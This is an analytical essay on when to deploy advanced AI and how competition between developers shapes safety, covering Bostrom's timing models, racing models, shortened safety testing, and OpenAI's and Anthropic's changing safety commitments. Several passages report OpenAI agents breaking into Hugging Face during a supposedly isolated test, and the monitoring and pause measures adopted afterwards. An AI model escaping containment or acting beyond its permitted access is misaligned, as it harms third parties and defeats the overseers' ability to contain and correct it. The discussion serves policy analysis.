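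Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. This limit is so high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33%.

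The more useful models let people wait while safety improves. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of a disastrous launch, but it also means that some people die who might have been saved. A simplified version shows how these pull against each other. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1/40), *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. Total expected life is greatest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*), or immediately if it is already lower. With a starting risk of 50%, this gives:

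| Yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe | Launch when the risk reaches | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Already low enough | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate, as Bostrom also finds. If safety improves very slowly, waiting achieves too little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer wait, because it shrinks the value of those extra centuries. Reluctance to gamble with one's life usually favours a longer wait too, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence favours a shorter one.

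Bostrom's main model drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Phase 1 is the time until AGI is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is any deliberate pause after that. In Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems, so they make moderate progress. Once AGI exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months of Phase 2, fast progress for about another year, then years at the Phase 1 rate, and very slow progress indefinitely after that.

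Under those assumptions, the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months to a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, hurrying through Phase 1 is worthwhile because it brings the rapid safety gains of Phase 2 sooner. This is close to a formal version of Altman's idea of giving up time now to gain time later, except that the later time comes from a deliberate pause rather than a lack of spare chips.

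With safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results rather than being fixed in advance. In one version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the AGI is, and researchers test it each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after repeated failures. Bostrom notes that testing is useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

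Bostrom's waiting times depend heavily on his ethical assumptions. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, so extinction matters because some eight billion people would die, not because future generations would be lost. He leaves the view that counts future generations for later work, but his 2003 research found that, on that view, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. His waiting times are therefore unsuitable for anyone who gives much weight to future generations. Among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off makes the best date even earlier.

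The safety windfall in Phase 2 is also an assumption. It depends on a developer being able to hold a finished AGI for a year or more and study it without serious harm. The main model puts the entire risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a supposedly isolated test. Bostrom considers a variant in which the general risk of death doubles during the pause, and finds that this shortens the best pause only modestly. But a large chance of losing control of the AGI while it was still in the laboratory would count against reaching AGI quickly, because the danger would begin before launch.

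Amodei and Bostrom therefore want developers to slow down at different points. Amodei would slow development before models reach critical levels of capability, so that safety work can keep up. Bostrom's model favours building AGI first and then delaying its deployment. If the largest safety gains come only from the finished system, Bostrom's approach is better for the people he counts. If researchers can already learn most of what they need from today's models, or if containment is unreliable, Amodei's approach is safer.

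Bostrom does not present his results as a policy. He writes that nobody fully controls the timing and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. A pause might come too early and leave people less willing to stop later. It might push the work towards less scrupulous developers or the military, or build up an overhang of chips and algorithms. It might also last until people could run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer hardware, when no government could control them.

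## Does early release speed up competition between developers?

The time a developer gains by moving in small steps is worth less if each release makes its rivals hurry. OpenAI's critics say the release of ChatGPT had this effect. They argue that a release shows competitors what is possible, draws money and users into the field, gives rivals something to copy, and leaves everyone less time for testing. The evidence is good for some of these claims and weak for others. None of it can show what would have happened if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

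These effects come from the release, not the size of the step. A company that built ten modest systems in private would give its rivals little to react to, at least until news of them leaked.

### What rivals learn from a release

The *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI's safety report on the model, defines "acceleration risk" as the chance that a launch would set off a race between developers, lower safety standards and shorten AI timelines. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how changes to the launch would affect this risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received. OpenAI had already spent months on safety work, but it launched GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra delay. The forecasts are only weak evidence that waiting would have reduced the risk, but they came from forecasters OpenAI had chosen itself.

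A later release shows that a product can alert competitors to a promising approach without explaining how to carry it out. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a reasoning model, and published charts in which the model's accuracy rose with the time it spent thinking, but OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model. Ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model with similar scores on some mathematics tests. Given the short gap, DeepSeek had probably started work before o1 appeared. The launch may have convinced DeepSeek that the approach deserved more money, but the dates alone can't confirm this.

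Rivals learned more from ChatGPT about demand than about technique. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the kind of network GPT models use. Google had also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, since 2021, but had let the public try it only in a restricted demonstration. Three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

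Google appears to have taken less care as well as less time. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (Grant and Weise, 2023) reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop Bard's launch because they thought the chatbot would make inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the article's sources, the director in charge of the review then altered the risk assessment. The director said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. At Microsoft, an executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about problems the company could fix later.

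Google's response to ChatGPT is the best evidence that one company's release can hurry another's. But Google already had the technology, so the episode shows only that ChatGPT brought a product forward, perhaps by many months, not that it led to a new capability. Showing that the release also brought AGI closer would take a further argument about its effect on funding.

### Money, users and copying

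ChatGPT created a market that its competitors could also sell to. Anthropic had no product on general sale when ChatGPT came out. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent much of this money on computing, which developers need to serve customers and to train stronger models.

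Fortune (2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as having spent much of the past year "one-upping each other" with new models to win business customers and justify their valuations. Nobody can tell from the revenue figures how much of the growth ChatGPT caused. Models that write working software would have found buyers without it, though investors might have taken longer to notice.

Copying depends more directly on release. Rivals can query a model, collect its answers and train their own model on them, a method called distillation. This requires access to the model, so a system used only internally is safe from distillation unless somebody steals its weights or outputs.

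In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University showed how cheap distillation could be. They generated 52,000 examples with one of OpenAI's models and used them to train a small model, Alpaca, for less than $600 in all. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) then found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's confident style much better than its knowledge. Human raters liked their answers, but the training hardly improved the models on tasks that the examples did not cover. Distillation became more useful once models could write out long chains of reasoning. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 samples prepared with its own reasoning model, R1, which made them much better at mathematics.

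In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude at scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during this period, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The claim links release to copying directly, but it comes from a competitor that also wants tighter American controls on chip exports to China, and the number of exchanges does not show how much the three developers' models improved. A company that can distil a model also still needs its own engineers, data and chips.

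### Did testing get shorter?

The allegation that matters most for safety is that competition reduces the time for testing. The best evidence is a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date, and that staff had received invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

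Criddle (2025), in the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, cited eight people familiar with the testing, who said competitive pressure had shortened it over time. Staff and outside groups had only days to assess the latest models, compared with months previously. Some testers were to get less than a week with the reasoning model o3. They had six months with GPT-4, and one of them recalled that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

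OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That may be true, and since a thousand automated trials in a day can cover more than a month of work by hand, the number of days spent testing is a poor measure of quality. But automated tests are best at finding faults that someone has already thought of. In April 2025, the same month as Criddle's article, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had passed the tests but that some of the human testers disliked. That month OpenAI also said that it might relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones, which amounts to saying that rivals can affect its standards.

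However, OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, when competition was at least as fierce, so pressure doesn't determine every decision. Rivals may not be the only cause of the pressure, either. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic has acknowledged that if AI comes to build its own successors, new models could arrive too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. A developer with no competitors could also have this problem.

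### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can cut safety to improve its chance of winning. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works with probability *s*, where *s* is the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

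A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the second team must cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the fraction of the payoff it loses when its rival wins. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose before the second team does better by cutting safety to overtake it. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety.

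| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if *e* = 1 | Chance of disaster if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (small) | 90% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 (large) | 20% | 0% |

In this model, a lead of 1 equals the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. When the lead is small, the result is very bad even if the teams are only half hostile. The second team always loses, but if it is close behind, the winner has to be reckless to stay ahead.

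More teams usually raise the risk, since the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The paper's formulas give the average risk before anyone knows who will be ahead. In the next table, capabilities vary at random over a range of 1, so capability and recklessness matter about equally.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
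|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they are. If a team doesn't know whether it is strong or weak, each cut in safety only slightly improves its chance of winning, and it adds risk in all the cases where the team would have won anyway. Once two teams learn that they are nearly level, both know that a small cut in safety by either could decide the race.

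The model gives only patchy support to the argument some people draw from it against publishing or releasing anything that shows rivals how strong a system is. An AI company already has a fair idea of what it can do, so a release mostly moves the situation from the fourth column to the fifth. With two half-hostile teams, that lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a team that can see it has a clear lead no longer has to cut safety as a precaution. With two fully hostile teams and capability twice as important, the same move raises the risk from 33% to 42%. Whether openness helps depends on how hostile the teams are and how much they could gain by being careless, and nobody has measured either.

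The model also doesn't include any releases. Teams compete in one race for one prize, and nobody learns anything from a weaker system along the way. Precautions make the winner's AI safer but never help a team win, although in real markets customers will sometimes pay for an AI system that behaves reliably. The model does show well that competition can lead a team to take risks it would never take alone, even when nobody is stupid or malicious.

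### RAND's race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model a race between countries instead of teams. They object that the older model leaves out why anyone invests in the race at all. In their model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The report defines AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, so it assumes the discontinuity that OpenAI rejects.

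The first country to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons or war.

Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is the increase in its chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning rather than losing. RAND gives no figures, but with illustrative values of my own, *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

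| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cost 10: keep to baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Shared cost 10: accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| Shared cost 25: keep to baseline | 60 | 19 |
| Shared cost 25: accelerate | 51 | 35 |

At a cost of 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both held back. At a cost of 25, each country does best by doing the same as its rival. Both can then keep holding back if each trusts the other, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize ways for countries to verify what the other is doing.

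That second result depends on the debatable assumption that one country's acceleration creates all the risk and the other's adds none. A country that sees its rival racing therefore has no safety reason to hold back. If the second racer added more than 16 units of risk in this example, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced. The report lists added risk from a second racer among the changes that could alter its result.

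A repeated version is closer to incremental development. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn income from the AI they have so far. Each earns *C* if both keep to baseline, while a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If each country sticks to one strategy, restraint holds when ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*. If the cost is 25 and *p* is 0.9, restraint holds only if accelerating alone earns less than 1 extra unit a round. Fairly small profits from AI developed before AGI can therefore sustain a race even when the danger outweighs the prize.

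Abraham and colleagues modelled governments, and a company's incentives differ. Early release would affect a company's calculation because developers earn money before AGI exists by selling each new model. But early release could also weaken the reason to race. If it spread the benefits of AI so widely that coming second was nearly as good as coming first, *A* − *B* would shrink.

### Would someone else have released anyway?

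Defenders of early release reply that a company that holds back just lets another go first. By late 2022, for example, Google and Anthropic both had chatbots they could have released. As of late 2026, freely downloadable models trailed closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

But Google and Anthropic had those chatbots and were not releasing them, so 2022 is a poor example of inevitability. OpenAI may have brought the date forward by a few months or by more than a year. Even a few months is roughly what Amodei aimed to gain with his delay of late 2026. The reply is also suspect because every company can truthfully say that the others would go ahead without it, and the race consists of all of them acting on that reasoning.

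A better defence is that competition stops any one company from becoming too powerful. The 2013 model suggests that merging teams would usually reduce the risk of disaster, but it leaves out what a sole winner might do with an AI that works as intended. Someone who fears a dictatorship more than an accident could reasonably want more competitors than the number that minimises that risk in the model.

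Falling prices suggest that developers are really competing. Yeni Şafak reports that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, and that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has led the market for long. It is less clear that this competition guards against a concentration of power at the stage that matters. Google and Amazon are Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. A company can also sell an older model to everyone while using a much stronger one itself, and outsiders then learn very little from the older model's price about who is ahead.

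### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic replies instead that a careful company can improve the race by taking part in it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". It means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market-like forces to make other companies adopt them. Rivals can copy published safety techniques, and good practices attract talented people whom other companies also want. Amodei insists that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

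His example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

The best public evidence on whether developers copy each other's safety practices comes from their written policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published rules that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Imitation is a natural explanation, although a document is easier to copy than the conduct it describes. Another explanation is that the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November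 2023.

A company that delays a release can also show rivals that it is willing to hold back. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines costly signals, which are believable because the sender gives something up to send them. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 but kept it off the market until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. The paper treats that delay as a costly signal of restraint and a way to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". It also concludes that ChatGPT's launch drowned out the message of care OpenAI tried to send with its report on GPT-4. Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and Sam Altman objected to the paper shortly before the board briefly removed him as chief executive.

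The delay could not reassure rivals, because they did not know Anthropic was withholding a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those months. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview from general release was public at the time, so rivals could at least take it into account.

Amodei concedes the main difficulty, writing that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall, despite many mistakes.

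Critics think this concession undermines most of the argument. A company that must lead to influence others has to build frontier models, sell them and spend the proceeds on better ones. Each of these puts pressure on the rivals whose behaviour it hopes to improve. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 after OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, even though Amodei had called on developers to slow the release of new capabilities. One could answer that he asked everybody to slow down and never promised to do so alone, but a company with no interest in slowing down would behave the same way.

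He rejects a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the 2013 model, this is a high level of enmity, which makes a narrow lead very dangerous. He may well be right about those states, but if he is, the leading developer needs a larger lead for the race to be safe, and a large lead is hard to keep when each release gives competitors something to copy.

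The public evidence is not enough to settle whether Anthropic has done more to raise standards or to speed up competition. The acceleration is better documented, since it shows up in sales and in the speed of its models' progress, while the evidence for higher standards is mostly Amodei's own testimony.

### What the money rewards

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed publicly on 26 October 2026 ahead of a stock-market listing, gives an unusually clear view of these incentives because a company risks being sued if it misleads investors in such a document. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and the company warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*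 (2026) adds that the company considers increasingly capable models essential for attracting customers and growing, and that stronger safeguards can delay these models and weaken its competitive position.

Many of the customers behind the 80% figure simply move to the newest model when it appears. If Anthropic launched a few months late, it would not lose four-fifths of its income, because most of those customers would keep paying for the old model unless a rival had something better. The risk of losing them to a rival makes delay expensive. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, and many of them can cut back whenever they like.

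Falling behind competitors may already have slowed Anthropic's growth. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. Almost any other company would welcome the third-quarter figure, but it was disappointing for one that investors value at over a trillion dollars. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when the company's models had fallen behind in practical quality, though he also mentions a seasonal dip and customers' concerns about data retention.

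Since late 2025, Anthropic has also promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 rate. It owes much of this even if its customers use little. A New York Times tally that includes conditional agreements reaches $807 billion. These contracts make sense only if sales keep rising quickly, so they give the company a reason to keep releasing models.

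Safety measures can delay development and reduce revenue. Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its technology against theft. It also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, so enforcing those rules more strictly would reduce its sales.

Anthropic's corporate structure gives it some protection from pressure to move faster. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Its seven founders will hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes, so new investors could not easily force them to hurry. But Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the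 same terms. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus the same way, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

That claim is about falling behind competitors, not going bankrupt. Anthropic could afford a delay of several months, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and Mowshowitz counts it as already profitable. Giving up its place at the front would be harder, because its investors are paying for that position and Amodei's strategy also depends on it.

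## Which safety promises came with the strategy, and were they kept?

A developer under this much pressure to stay ahead can reassure outsiders by binding itself in advance. OpenAI took some steps toward this in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the 2023 essay that set out its case for gradual release. On a generous count, the essay contains seven commitments. Only one is conditional on a future change, with OpenAI saying it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. Three others describe how the company was organised at the time. OpenAI described independent audits and public standards only as important, and it said it would become more cautious as AGI approached without specifying how to measure its caution or how close AGI was.

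| Commitment in 2023 | Exact condition | Who could enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing caution | Systems "get closer to AGI" | OpenAI | Partly kept: OpenAI paused training and cancelled a release in 2026, but only after a serious failure |
| Change of release plans | Harms of deployment, such as help to malicious actors or an unsafe race, come to outweigh the benefits | OpenAI; its nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release | Not invoked: OpenAI has delayed single models and kept the strategy |
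| Independent audits | Before the release of new systems | Nobody | Optional, at OpenAI's discretion |
| Helping a rival instead of racing | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first | OpenAI decides; two state attorneys general could press it | Still in the Charter, missing from OpenAI's 2026 principles |
| Capped returns | None; the cap applied to shareholders at all times | The nonprofit, which had a right to profits above the cap | Abolished in October 2025 |
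| Nonprofit control | None; the nonprofit could override any for-profit interest | The nonprofit's board and the attorneys general | Narrowed to choosing directors and deciding on safety |
| Public standards for stopping a training run | None | Nobody | OpenAI has its own rules and still calls for shared ones |

OpenAI's record on caution is mixed, because it became more careful after an accident, whereas the essay had promised more care beforehand. In August 2026 the company made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. The monitoring is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. No monitoring of this kind had been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, as chief scientist Jakub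 Pachocki explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI also paused training in September, at what its *People must remain in control of the future* calls "a real competitive cost".

The promise to change plans is weak for a different reason. OpenAI never said how to weigh the benefits of deployment against the harms, so no outsider can show that the condition has been met. By late 2026 there was evidence of both malicious use and a race, two of the harms that the essay said could shift the balance, but OpenAI can answer that the benefits have grown too. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still counted iterative deployment among the most important things OpenAI had figured out.

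OpenAI has done more on audits than it has bound itself to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, before releasing its Astra model, the company said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking ability. Its written policy requires outside testing only if the company thinks a model warrants it and testers are available. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI urged California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with measures including independent audits. Such a law would also bind its rivals, which may be why the company finds it easier to support than a rule for itself.

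### What the 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, writes in Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* that Microsoft, the first big investor, could earn at most 100 times its initial investment. That allowed a return of $100 billion on the first $1 billion, so the cap, as intended, would have mattered only if OpenAI became extremely profitable. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI adopted a structure without caps, and a year later it had done so.

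OpenAI also nearly abandoned nonprofit control. In December 2024 it proposed that the business run itself while the nonprofit took up charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, pushed back, and OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025. The final deal, in October 2025, turned the business into a public benefit corporation and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares and some specific powers.

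Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

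These powers are narrower than the old ones but easier to enforce, because they are written into an agreement with a state official. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, called the result a substantial improvement on that plan but a significant downgrade from the structure it replaced. The mission no longer has to come first outside safety and security, and the coalition gave lobbying as an example of where that could matter. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any year by a two-thirds vote. The Foundation can halt a release, but it will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a financial reason to let releases go ahead.

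Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If the committee stopped a release against management's wishes, that would be such evidence. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was not such a case, as far as the public can tell, since OpenAI's head of safety systems explained and defended it.

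A clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival that gets close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists as one condition that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain welcomed this as a renewed commitment, but noted that the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

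Six months later Altman published five new principles, none of which mentions helping a rival. Leaving the promise out does not repeal it in the Charter, and the state agreements still refer to the Charter, so Euronews (2026) went too far in taking the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The new text does have a looser substitute, in which Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". It specifies no trigger and no duty to help anyone overtake OpenAI.

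The old trigger may be close to being met. Someone who believes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of how soon Claude will automate Anthropic's research could argue that Anthropic already has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI within two years. OpenAI could reply that it expects to reach AGI just as soon, or that Anthropic is not the sort of project the clause describes. Either answer would settle the question, because OpenAI decides whether the clause applies.

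### OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI first published more definite rules for its own models in December 2023. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards while still in development. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

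The framework also covers the case in which a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of ability, if it has rigorously confirmed the facts and if

- it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

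Fortune (2025) reports that critics singled out this provision. The provision does have some logic. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99 dangerous requests in 100, and an equally capable rival's block 20. Most attackers would use the rival's model, so OpenAI could block only 90 without adding much danger, and its legitimate users would get fewer refusals. But the third condition is weakest when the rival's safeguards are worst. If the rival has none, almost any safeguard counts as more protective. The first condition is then nearly the only constraint, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

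*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis on an AI safety forum, concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". It criticized the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and the company for not yet having worked out its response to Critical models.

Astra tested that response in early August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, along with about two weeks of training for deployment, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Other work on the model continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release.

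Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how one reads it. On a strict reading, the company should have halted all development in August, when it already suspected that Astra was Critical. On a formal reading, the rule applied only once OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, and because it had specified the safeguards by then, no halt was required. The rule can require very little on this reading, because the same company decides when a halt begins and what will end it. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that it was still rewriting the framework in mid-August.

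### Would Anthropic stop alone?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began in September 2023 with a firmer rule. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The pause did not depend on what anyone else did. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records later changes to the policy.

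| Version | Change that bears on stopping |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Keeps the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but drops fixed tests and allows six months between full assessments instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the present one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires the security standard then being prepared to stop sophisticated insiders |
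| 3.0, February 2026 | Ends the promise to stop alone; delay becomes compulsory only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic may pause in other situations too |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the definition of dramatic AI-driven acceleration |

Anthropic defends version 3.0 by arguing that the danger to the world depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped while others carried on, it says, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

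The policy now requires Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic must at least match them. Neither situation covers a close race in which one rival is careless. That is the race most people worry about, and Amodei's own estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests it is also the most likely.

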